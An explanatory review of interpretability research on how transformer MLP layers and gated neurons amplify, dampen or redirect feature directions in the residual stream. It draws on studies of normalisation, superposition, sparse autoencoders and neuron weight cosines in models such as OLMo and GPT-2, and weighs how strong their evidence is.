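# How MLP layers amplify, dampen and redirect feature directions in language models

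## Background: the residual stream, MLP layers and superposition

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It holds a long vector of numbers for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what such networks compute, have found that many properties of a text correspond to directions in this vector space. For example, one direction might represent "French" and another "past tense". An MLP layer can strengthen a direction, weaken it, or respond to it by adding a different one. Researchers don't yet know how often MLPs do each of these, or whether they favour the directions that matter for the text.

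### The residual stream and the MLP update

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of the residual stream, a vector at each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, which is a learned vector, and every attention and MLP layer adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

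If $h$ is the stream just before an MLP layer, the stream just after it is

$$h' = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(h)),$$

where norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum with one term for each of them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\hat h) = \sum_u n_u\, o_u, \qquad n_u = g(r_u \cdot \hat h), \qquad \hat h = \mathrm{norm}(h).$$

Neuron $u$ takes the inner product of the rescaled stream with its reading weights $r_u$, puts the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and multiplies its output weight $o_u$ by the number that comes out. A common choice of $g$ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron whose reading weights point away from the stream adds nothing at all. Talk of a neuron "reading" one direction and "writing" another is shorthand for this arithmetic. (Many recent models have gated neurons, with two reading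 vectors instead of one.)

Since the residual stream is a sum, the logits are too. Ferrando and colleagues write them with one term for each attention head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. Each term is that component's direct contribution to a token's score. A component also affects the score indirectly, through later layers that use its output, but this sum does not separate out those effects.

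Without the function $g$, the MLP would reduce to a single matrix, which treats a given direction the same way whatever the text is about. Such a layer could favour "French" over "past tense" everywhere, but it could not do so only where French is relevant. Apart from the overall scale that norm sets, an MLP's sensitivity to context comes from $g$, which switches neurons on for some inputs and off for others.

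### Feature directions and the tools for finding them

Let $v$ be a feature direction, scaled to length 1. The projection $v \cdot h$ measures how much of the feature the stream contains: if $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the answer is 3. Behind this measurement is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state it as

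$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of property $j$ in the text and $w_j$ is the direction that carries it. The hypothesis probably does not cover everything. Shi and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that models represent days, months and years with circular shapes in two-dimensional subspaces, and a single direction describes a circle badly.

A linear probe uses labelled examples, such as French and non-French text, to find the weighted sum of the vector's entries that best predicts the label. These weights give a direction. A successful probe shows that the property is readable, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that even randomly initialised networks make many properties linearly readable. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers, to show which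 tokens the intermediate vector makes most likely.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions without labels and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model by Anthropic. Fewer than 300 of these directions were active on a typical token. Together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the reconstruction is useful but incomplete.

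### Amplifying, dampening and redirecting

An MLP layer changes the component along $v$ by

$$v \cdot h' - v \cdot h = \sum_u n_u\,(v \cdot o_u).$$

When $v \cdot h$ is positive, a positive sum makes the component grow and a negative sum makes it shrink. But a layer amplifies or dampens a direction, as meant here, only if it responds to that direction. If a layer adds to "French" because it detected a mention of Paris, and would have added just as much had the stream contained no "French" component, it is not amplifying "French". A layer redirects $v$ when it writes some other direction $w$ in response to $v$, as when a vector for the Eiffel Tower goes in and a vector for Paris comes out.

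One way to test for a response is to nudge the stream slightly along $v$, leave the rest alone, and watch the output. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(h))$ with respect to $h$, a small nudge along $v$ comes out of the layer multiplied by

$$1 + v^\top J v.$$

This number is the local gain. A gain above 1 means amplification, a gain between 0 and 1 means dampening, and a negative gain means the layer reverses the nudge. The quantity $w^\top J v$ measures redirection from $v$ to $w$. The gain can differ from the raw change in $v \cdot h$, because a layer may add a large fixed amount along $v$ yet barely respond to small changes along $v$ in its input.

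A gain above 1 shows little about meaning, because a layer that made every component 5% larger would amplify irrelevant directions along with relevant ones. Evidence of selective amplification requires a larger gain along directions relevant to the current text than along matched directions that are irrelevant or random. A random vector is a poor control because a trained model may never produce anything much like it, and a layer could respond weakly to it for that reason alone. A fairer control is a real feature that is absent from the current text but has about the same strength as the relevant feature when it does occur.

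### The claim that MLPs sharpen what is relevant

In *Curved Inference*, Manson (2025) asserts that attention bends the path a token's vector takes through the layers, and that MLPs "sharpen or redirect" it, often "enhancing its alignment with task-relevant directions in the model". This effectively describes selective amplification.

Manson treated the successive states of the residual stream as points on a curve and measured how far the curve moves at each layer (salience) and how sharply it turns (curvature). Movement counts only to the extent that it would change the logits. Manson ran two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, on 20 sets of short prompts across seven domains. Each set had a neutral sentence, such as an instruction to practise a delivery "repeatedly", and four emotionally or morally charged variants, with "desperately" or "passionately" in place of the neutral word.

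In LLaMA, strongly positive wording shifted the curvature more than moderately positive wording (mean absolute shift 0.0085 against 0.0063, p = 0.006), and salience followed the same pattern (11.1 against 7.4, p = 0.016). The difference was not significant for negative wording, and none of the comparisons was significant in Gemma. Average curvature barely changed. In LLaMA it was 0.0743 for neutral prompts and 0.0750 for strongly negative prompts, which had the highest average.

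These results do not isolate the role of MLPs. Manson recorded the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the stream itself, and found a consistent signal only in the stream. The argument for the MLPs' role is that the stream changes only when attention and MLP layers add to it, so the bends must come from them. This is true, but it would also be true of a network with random weights, and it does not separate MLPs from attention. Curvature is also the wrong measure for the claim, because a layer bends the path whenever its output points away from the path's current direction, whether that output sharpens a relevant feature, erases one or adds noise.

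Manson acknowledges most of these limitations. *Curved Inference* leaves the attribution of bends to particular layers for future work, and it has no random-weight baseline or interventions. Its sequel, *Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025), samples the stream after every attention layer and every MLP layer, which is the resolution needed to tell their effects apart, but its main new metric adds all the steps back together. *Curved Inference* states the sharpening hypothesis clearly but offers very little evidence for it. Testing the hypothesis would require tracking named directions through MLP layers and comparing them with controls.

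### Absolute and relative dampening

The rescaling step can also make a direction fade without any layer subtracting from it. The original version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Ferrando and colleagues note that newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both versions remove the stream's overall length before the next layer's weights are applied, leaving only the proportions between components.

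Adding to one direction therefore shrinks the others after normalisation. For example, a stream of $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so dividing by its length gives the next layer $(0.60, 0.80)$. (RMSNorm also multiplies this by a constant, which makes no difference here.) If an MLP adds 4 to the first coordinate, the stream becomes $(7, 4)$, with length about 8.06, and the next layer receives $(0.87, 0.50)$. The second coordinate is still 4, but its normalised value has fallen by more than a third. This is relative dampening, which lowers $v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$ and may leave $v \cdot h$ unchanged, whereas absolute dampening lowers $v \cdot h$ itself.

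The relative effect can be large in real models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the length of the stream in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, grows by about 4.5% a layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers it grows by a factor of nearly 5, so a component written by an early layer and left unchanged afterwards would end up with about a fifth of its original share of the stream.

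MLPs contribute to the growth. When Heimersheim and Turner fed the MLP layers random vectors of standard size, the outputs grew with depth at the observed rate, at least from layer 30 to layer 43, which suggests that the growth is partly built into the weights. However, random inputs gave much larger outputs than real ones, and none of the individual MLP weight norms grew at the expected rate. The fraction of active neurons did rise from layer 5 to about layer 20.

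Heimersheim and Turner guess that training produces this growth because writing new features slightly larger than the old ones is much easier than erasing the old ones. To erase a component exactly, a layer has to write its negative at the right size, but the layer receives only the normalised stream and so has no direct access to that size. They also report that the stream gets shorter in some models from the research group EleutherAI, which is hard to square with their guess. They suggest that a model might learn to predict the normalisation scale well enough to erase components.

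It is also unclear how much a model needs the rescaling. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from models as large as GPT-2 XL, and they describe its role at inference as poorly understood. If those models work without it, they do not need relative dampening. In the accompanying post of the same name, the group also tested a common shortcut that estimates a component's direct effect on the logits while holding the normalisation scale fixed. Removing a component changes the length of the stream and therefore the scale of everything else. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the shortcut was off by about 50% on average. That figure covers heads only, but the same caution applies to MLPs in the sum of contributions described above.

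### Superposition and interference

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and $d$ is a few thousand in a typical language model. Templeton and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis as the idea that networks represent more than $d$ features by using directions that are almost perpendicular. For any fixed tolerance, the number of such directions that fit grows exponentially with $d$. Even two random unit vectors have a typical cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for $d = 4096$.

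The price is interference. For unit-length feature directions, reading along $w_i$ gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j),$$

that is, the true strength of feature $i$ plus a contribution from every other active feature that overlaps with it. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, show the effect at its crudest. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the other two are −0.5 each, although neither feature is present.

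With thousands of dimensions, each overlap between feature directions is tiny, but many features are active at once. Suppose 300 features are active at strength 1 in a space of 4096 dimensions, with directions that overlap like random vectors. The interference on an absent feature then has a typical size of $\sqrt{300/4096}$, or about 0.27, compared with a true signal of 1. If the model has a million absent features, roughly a hundred of them will by chance read above 1, as strongly as an active feature. This is why theorists expect networks to need some form of error correction, which removes interference while preserving the signal of active features.

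Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other. Overlap alone does not make a useful code, so a single decoding procedure must also recover the strength of every feature to within a stated error.

### Why the evidence from language models is indirect

In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and can read their directions off the weights, so the definition is easy to check. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers have to estimate the directions before they can count them or measure their overlaps, and each estimation method relies on its own assumptions.

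Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence for superposition, although they first made the idea attractive. Two features on perpendicular directions will both activate the same neurons if the directions sit at 45° to the neuron axes, even when there are no more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that training can produce mixed neurons even when every feature could have had its own dimension. They also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent-looking patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

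A probing study of the Pythia models by Gurnee and colleagues, described in the survey, comes closer to showing superposition. In early layers, single neurons that fired on a particular compound word also fired on unrelated word sequences, but for one compound, the sum of three such neurons identified it almost perfectly. This would be expected if features were encoded across shared neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the model has more features than neurons, and the pattern could also come from a combination of finer features.

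Another kind of evidence comes from how loss falls as models get wider. If feature directions are spread evenly over a space of width $d$, their squared overlaps average $1/d$. Liu and colleagues argued from a toy model that the loss should then fall in proportion to $1/d$. Across open language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. They counted every vocabulary token as a feature and examined only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers that contain the MLPs.

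SAEs find millions of interpretable directions in much narrower spaces, as superposition would lead one to expect, but they do not supply the missing direct evidence, because the experimenter sets the number of directions in advance and the method assumes superposition. The number of directions is also a poor measure of how many features a model has. About 65% of the directions in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, warn that 30 million learned directions would not establish 30 million features, because many of them probably overlap in meaning. Shi and colleagues also report a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

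## How a single neuron amplifies, dampens or redirects a direction

Researchers have to estimate a language model's features, but they know its weights exactly. A neuron's weights show which direction it reads, which direction it writes and how closely the two align. From these, researchers can work out much, but not all, of what the neuron can do to a feature.

### Neurons with one reading direction

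The simplest case is an ungated neuron that reads a unit direction $u$, has a threshold $b$, and writes $c$ times the same direction. Let $a$ be the component of the stream along $u$, and leave out the rescaling step for the moment. The neuron turns $a$ into

$$a' = a + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

Suppose the threshold is $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5$. A component of 1 exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so the neuron adds 0.25 and the component grows to 1.25. A component of 0.1 is below the threshold, so it stays at 0.1. With $c = -1$, the neuron dampens every component above the threshold to 0.5, because $a - (a - b) = b$. The local gain is 1 below the threshold and $1 + c$ above it. If $c$ is below −1, the gain above the threshold is negative, so the neuron overshoots, pushing the component below the threshold, and reverses the direction of small changes.

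This neuron responds to the strength of the "French" component, whether or not French matters to the text. It can respond to context only if its reading weights also include a second direction. Suppose the neuron reads the sum of $a$ and a context signal $s$, with a threshold of 1. If $a = 0.8$, the neuron leaves the component unchanged when $s = 0$ but fires when $s = 0.7$. However, a context signal of 1.5 fires the neuron even when $a$ is zero, and the neuron then writes $u$ into a stream that contained none of it.

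If the threshold is low enough, the neuron is always on. Then $a' = (1 + c)\,a - cb$, so the gain is $1 + c$ for every input. Such a neuron can dampen a direction, but not selectively.

Most neurons do not write exactly the direction they read. If the output weight has length 1 and a cosine of $k$ with $u$, its component along $u$ is $k$, and its component at right angles to $u$ has length $\sqrt{1 - k^2}$. When $k = 0$, the neuron redirects without changing the component along $u$.

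*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a direct test of this wiring in a transformer with ungated GELU neurons (GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU). The experimenters chose a neuron in layer 10 whose output weights promote the token "around", and added a vector along its reading weights to the stream at layer 8. The neuron's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" climbed from rank 1116 to rank 32. With that neuron switched off, the same vector only moved the token from rank 981 to rank 869. About 90% of the promotion therefore went through the neuron. Over twelve neurons, the figure was 86%, but it dropped to 55% when the experimenters estimated the direction from a neuron's activations rather than taking it from the weights.

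So the reading and writing directions in the weights are good guides to what the neuron does when it is strongly driven. But a push of 24 standard deviations is far outside what ordinary text produces, and the experiment doesn't show how much these neurons matter on ordinary text.

### Gated neurons

Most recent open models use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, study these neurons through their weights. In the common SwiGLU design, which Llama and OLMo use, a neuron adds

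$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream, where $x$ is the rescaled stream and $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1 + e^{-z})$. The number in front of $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's activation. Gemma models use GELU in place of Swish, with otherwise identical arithmetic.

Swish is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. It differs from ReLU in between, where it dips below zero to a minimum of about −0.28 near $z = -1.28$.

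Take a neuron whose $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with each other. If the gate reading is 2 and the input reading is 1, Swish gives 1.76 and the activation is 1.76. The neuron adds $1.76 \times 0.6 = 1.06$ along $w_{\text{in}}$ and $1.76 \times 0.8 = 1.41$ at right angles to it. It more than doubles the component it read and also writes an even larger amount of something else, so it amplifies and redirects at once. Other readings give different results (again leaving out the rescaling):

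| Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Component along $w_{\text{in}}$ | Added at right angles | Effect along $w_{\text{in}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 1 → 2.06 | 1.41 | Amplifies |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | −1 → −2.06 | −1.41 | Amplifies |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.19 | 1 → 0.89 | −0.15 | Dampens |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.19 | −1 → −0.89 | 0.15 | Dampens |

When the input reading changes sign, so does the activation. The neuron then subtracts its output weight instead of adding it, which makes a negative component more negative. An ungated ReLU neuron can't do this because its activation is never below zero. A weakly negative gate reading makes Swish negative too, which reverses the neuron's effect, so the same weights that amplified the direction now dampen it. The reversed effect is at most about a sixth as large as the effect at a gate reading of 2.

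A neuron with a cosine of −0.6 has the opposite effect in every row. It reduces a component of 1 to −0.06, nearly erasing it, when the gate reading is 2. It raises the same component to 1.11 when the gate reading is −0.5.

The local gain makes the dependence on context explicit. Write $g$ for the gate reading and $i$ for the input reading. Along a unit direction $v$, the neuron contributes

$$\big[\,\mathrm{Swish}'(g)\; i\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot v) + \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot v)\,\big]\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot v)$$

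to the layer's gain. The first term is the effect of moving the gate reading, and the second is the effect of moving the input reading. If only $w_{\text{in}}$ reads $v$, the first term vanishes and the gate sets how strongly the neuron amplifies or dampens $v$. If only $w_{\text{gate}}$ reads $v$, the second term vanishes and the sign of the input reading decides between amplifying and dampening.

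A gated neuron is therefore about the simplest device that could selectively amplify a direction. It could amplify "French" in proportion to another direction that marks French as relevant, and unlike the ungated neuron with a context signal, it writes nothing when the input reading is zero. We can't tell from the formula whether trained gates respond to anything like relevance, so that has to be tested empirically.

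### Does the negative part of Swish matter?

Interpretability researchers have often treated Swish and GELU as if they were ReLU, which ignores the last two rows of the table. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) challenges this habit. A pre-activation is the input to the nonlinear function; in a gated neuron, it is the gate reading. The paper studies a small set of neurons that separate similar inputs from each other and whose values are distributed very differently from a bell curve. In models with smooth activation functions, such as Llama and Pythia, that difference is concentrated among negative pre-activations. OPT, which uses ReLU, has no comparable structure there, as one would expect.

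Kong and colleagues conclude that the negative region plays an active role in these neurons. They are a sparse group, so the average neuron may not make much use of negative Swish values. But an analysis that records only large positive activations can miss part of a neuron's function, as in one of the case studies below.

### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons by two cosines. The first is between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, and they count it as clearly positive above 0.5 and clearly negative below −0.5. The second is between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$. They use only its absolute value because its sign is uninformative by itself: flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses it without changing what the neuron does.

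| Cosine of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | $w_{\text{out}}$ also aligned with $w_{\text{gate}}$ | $w_{\text{out}}$ not aligned with $w_{\text{gate}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

In their running example, the stream contains the prediction "review" for the next token. In a pure enrichment neuron, all three weight vectors lie along "review", and the neuron responds to "review" by writing more of it. A pure depletion neuron instead writes the opposite direction, "minus review".

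The gate controls the gain in two types of neuron, conditional enrichment and conditional depletion. In a conditional enrichment neuron, $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ lie along "review", but the gate responds to something else, such as "the next token is a verb". When the gate is open, the neuron amplifies whichever of "review" or "minus review" is present. A conditional depletion neuron shrinks it instead.

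A proportional change neuron swaps the roles of the two reading vectors. Its gate and output weights lie along "review", and $w_{\text{in}}$ lies along the direction for "the next token is a verb". If the stream contains "review", the neuron adds more of it when a verb is likely and subtracts it when a verb is unlikely. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction that neither reading vector detects, so it comes closest to pure redirection.

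Pure enrichment and depletion neurons affect the two ends of their direction differently. A depletion neuron, for example, dampens one end and weakly amplifies the other. Suppose its gate and input vectors point along $u$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ points along $-u$. If $u$ is strongly present, both readings are positive and the neuron subtracts $u$. If the stream instead contains a weak $-u$, both readings are negative. Swish of the gate reading is also negative, so multiplying it by the input reading gives a positive activation. The neuron again subtracts $u$, which strengthens the $-u$ already there.

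The cutoff of 0.5 is generous, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. At a cosine of 0.5, the output weight has a component of size 0.5 along $w_{\text{in}}$ and one of size 0.87 perpendicular to it, so a neuron that barely qualifies as an enrichment neuron redirects more than it amplifies. Still, 0.5 is about thirty times the typical cosine of two random directions in a 4096-dimensional stream, so training must have produced the alignment.

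### Double checking

In most of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are nearly perpendicular. When they inspected individual neurons, the two vectors still often seemed to detect the same concept, a pattern they call double checking.

A neuron's two reading vectors can be perpendicular to each other and still both partly align with the same concept. For example, if $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{in}} = (0, 1)$ and the concept lies along $(1, 1)$, each reading vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept.

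Gerstner and Schütze argue that this makes detection more precise. If both reading vectors were $(1, 0)$, the neuron would activate positively for half of all possible inputs. With the two perpendicular vectors, a substantial positive activation requires both readings to be positive, which holds for only a quarter of the plane. An unrelated feature along $(1, 0)$ has an overlap of 0.71 with the concept, so a neuron with both reading vectors along the concept would fire on that feature at a little under half the strength it has for the concept itself. The double-checking neuron has an input reading of zero for this feature, so it writes nothing.

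The argument covers only positive activations, though. A feature along $(1, -1)$ is perpendicular to the concept, so a neuron with both reading vectors along the concept would not respond to it. In the double-checking neuron, this feature produces a positive gate reading and a negative input reading, so the neuron activates negatively and subtracts its output weight in response to a feature unrelated to the concept. Double checking prevents some false positives but introduces this other kind of error, unless the features that would cause it are rare in practice.

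Multiplying two readings also creates a soft threshold. In a neuron whose reading vectors both have length 1 and point in the concept's direction, a presence of 1 gives an activation of 0.73, while a presence of 0.1 gives only 0.005, less than a hundredth as much. The gated neuron can therefore favour strong signals over weak ones, much as the ReLU neuron did, but without an explicit threshold.

### Where the classes occur

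Gerstner and Schütze computed these cosines for every neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The calculation needs no text and takes less than a minute per model. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a model presented as typical, 25% of neurons write to a direction they read; that is, they belong to any class except orthogonal output. In layers 7 to 11, the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In the late layers, fewer neurons write to a direction they read, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models also have many conditional depletion neurons in their middle-to-late layers.

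In OLMo-7B, about 35% of the 352,256 neurons fall into one of the two enrichment classes and about 4% into one of the two depletion classes. Almost all of the enrichment neurons are conditional. Only 847 neurons, or 0.24%, are unconditional depletion neurons. The summary that late layers "tend towards depletion" means that the typical late neuron has a slightly negative cosine, but very few neurons come close to writing the opposite of what they read.

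The boundary between the classes is also blurry. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons with both cosines near zero, as one would expect if orthogonal output neurons were a distinct group. In most layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the main cloud of neurons has $w_{\text{in}}$–$w_{\text{out}}$ cosines clearly above zero and extends across the 0.5 cutoff, so many neurons that count as "orthogonal output" still write a fair amount along $w_{\text{in}}$. The 25% figure depends heavily on the cutoff, but the drift from positive to negative medians does not.

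Counting neurons also leaves out how often each one is active. In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report a strong negative correlation between a neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$–$w_{\text{out}}$ cosine and how often its gate reading is positive. In their example calculation, which uses a single layer of OLMo-7B, the gate reading is positive less often for neurons that lean towards enrichment than for neurons that lean towards depletion. Depletion could therefore account for more of a layer's effect on the stream than we would expect from the number of depletion neurons.

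### Two neurons up close: "well" and "again"

The case studies by Gerstner and Schütze examine a neuron's weights alongside the text that activates it most strongly, taken from a sample of 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data. Neuron 28.9766 of OLMo-7B (neuron 9,766 of layer 28, counting from zero) is a conditional enrichment neuron for the word "well". The cosine between its $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is 0.60, as in the worked example above. Both vectors and the gate vector are close to "well" in the unembedding matrix, but the gate vector has a cosine of only 0.48 with $w_{\text{in}}$, so this is a case of double checking.

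The neuron's strongest activation, 18.6, comes after "Could have saved myself some time. Oh", where the text continues with ", well". Its strongest negative activation is only −3.7. This suggests that the neuron strengthens a prediction of "well" that is already in the residual stream.

Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer, is much harder to make sense of. It is a depletion neuron with a $w_{\text{in}}$–$w_{\text{out}}$ cosine of −0.85, close to the most extreme values that occur. Its output weight lies along "again", and both reading vectors lie along "minus again". (This is the sign convention of *GLUScope*. The 2025 paper flips $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, which describes the same neuron.)

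Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate reading is positive and the input reading negative in 67.7% of cases, so the two readings have the same sign at most 32.3% of the time. The cosine between the two reading vectors is 0.72, which would make the signs agree about 75% of the time if inputs were spread evenly over all directions. They are not spread evenly, so the cosine alone predicts the signs badly here.

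In the most common case, the gate detects evidence against "again", the input vector detects evidence for it, and the neuron subtracts "again" from the stream. In the strongest examples, the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The 2025 paper suggests that the neuron may keep the model from confusing these words with the similar "again".

When both readings are negative (17.34% of cases), the pattern is clearer. These activations often occur on words like "once", where "again" is a plausible or even the correct next token. The stream already contains some "again", the Swish output is slightly negative, and the product is positive, so the neuron adds more "again". This is the lopsidedness described earlier, where a depletion neuron weakly amplifies the opposite end of the direction it dampens. These activations reach at most 1.58, compared with extremes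 of 3.48 and −5.12 for the neuron as a whole, so a tool that listed only the largest activations would miss them, even though they are the only behaviour of this neuron that is easy to interpret.

In the remaining cases, the input reading is positive, meaning that the stream points towards "minus again" as measured by $w_{\text{in}}$. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in these cases. One of the strongest activations is on "door", before "often", and another is on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". The 2025 paper suggests that the stream sometimes ends up near "minus again" for unrelated reasons, because there are more features than dimensions, and that the neuron corrects this error by removing the unjustified component. But the only evidence offered is that the activations look random, and they would also look random if the neuron had a purpose the researchers didn't recognise,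 or no purpose.

The name of a class can be misleading even when the neuron is easy to interpret. A third neuron, 29.10900, is a conditional depletion neuron whose output weight promotes "these". Its two reading vectors respond to the absence of "these" from the stream and the presence of words like "today" and "nowadays". In a sentence about social media tools that "come and go at the drop of a hat", it promotes "these", presumably as the start of "these days". Its cosines class it as depletion because it reads the "minus these" direction and writes the opposite. But the neuron detects references to the present and promotes a phrase for them, which is redirection.

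### From weights to function

These neurons are not a representative sample. For five of the six classes, Gerstner and Schütze started with neurons that had an unusually clear effect on particular tokens, then chose the one whose output weight affects the most sharply defined set of tokens. All six neurons come from the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that critics could call this cherry-picking and that neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

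This is a serious gap, because most enrichment neurons are in the early and middle layers. The appendix lists some neurons from layer 4, based on what the paper calls a "quick and dirty" look at the weights. One of them activates on "Egypt", has all three vectors near the "Egypt" embedding, and promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". It seems to strengthen the concept while adding something related to it. Gerstner and Schütze guess that early enrichment neurons generally do this, and so help the model recall facts. They also guess that late depletion neurons remove attributes that the next token doesn't need. They planned to test both guesses by ablation, switching the neurons off and measuring what changes.

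The *GLUScope* paper contains no such ablations. Its reference list includes a submission by Gerstner and Schütze called *Weakening neurons*, whose title describes a newly discovered type of neuron as having "outsize influence", but the title alone is not evidence. The published support for the two guesses still comes only from weights and example texts.

The cosines are almost never close to 1, so nearly every enrichment neuron writes some new direction along with the one it read. One can't tell from the cosine whether the new part is noise, a shade of the same concept or a different concept, because that depends on what the directions mean. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". If the cosine between the two directions were 0.6, the neuron would count as enrichment, although most people would call it redirection.

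A neuron can also amplify or dampen directions that it reads only in part. Suppose an ungated neuron is switched on, and its reading and output vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Their cosine is zero, so the neuron adds nothing along its reading direction. But it contributes +0.5 to the gain along the direction halfway between the two vectors, and −0.5 along the direction of their difference. In general, if the cosine is $k$, the contributions range from $(k - 1)/2$ to $(k + 1)/2$. Every neuron therefore amplifies some directions and dampens others, unless its two vectors are exactly parallel or opposite.

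The cosine thus describes what a neuron does to its own reading vector, but a feature direction need not match any neuron's reading vector, and usually won't if features are in superposition. The essay *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, also points out that weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context, while each neuron contributes to several features, and to different ones in different contexts. The meaning of a single neuron's weights therefore depends on what else is active.

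A layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the gain along a feature is 1 plus the sum of all their contributions, so a hundred neurons could each amplify "French" slightly while the rest cancel them out. Cosines also leave out the lengths of the weight vectors and the typical size of the activations, which both affect how much a neuron adds. Gerstner and Schütze have established that training aligns what many neurons write with what they read, and that the alignment changes sign with depth. This doesn't imply that the layers amplify meaningful directions early on and dampen them later, or that they favour the relevant ones.

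### Why does GPT-2 look different?

In gated models, depletion neurons appear mostly in the last layers, which also conflicts with findings from an older architecture. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the reading and output weights of ungated GELU neurons in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. They found that almost all neurons that activate very frequently write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, and that these neurons sit mostly in the first quarter of the network.

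Gurnee and colleagues listed the result among several "mysteries" and did not explain it. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests what such a neuron does, but not why. A neuron that is nearly always on is close to linear, so if it writes against the direction it reads, it dampens that direction by a roughly fixed share, whatever the text is about.

Gerstner and Schütze take the contrast as evidence that gated models have a quite different internal structure from models with GELU or ReLU, and they question how far older findings about neurons carry over. They also cite Voita and colleagues, who found neurons in the early layers of OPT, a ReLU model, that detect specific tokens and then suppress them. Voita and colleagues did not use weight cosines, so the neurons they found may or may not be depletion neurons as defined here.

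The evidence supports the warning better than the explanation. GPT-2 and the twelve gated models also differ in their training data, age and often size, any of which could contribute. The two studies also don't measure quite the same thing. An ungated neuron has a single reading vector, which detects a direction and determines whether the neuron is on. A gated neuron uses separate vectors for these two functions, and only one of those vectors, $w_{\text{in}}$, is used in the cosine that changes sign with depth. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in their activation function and compare their neurons layer by layer.

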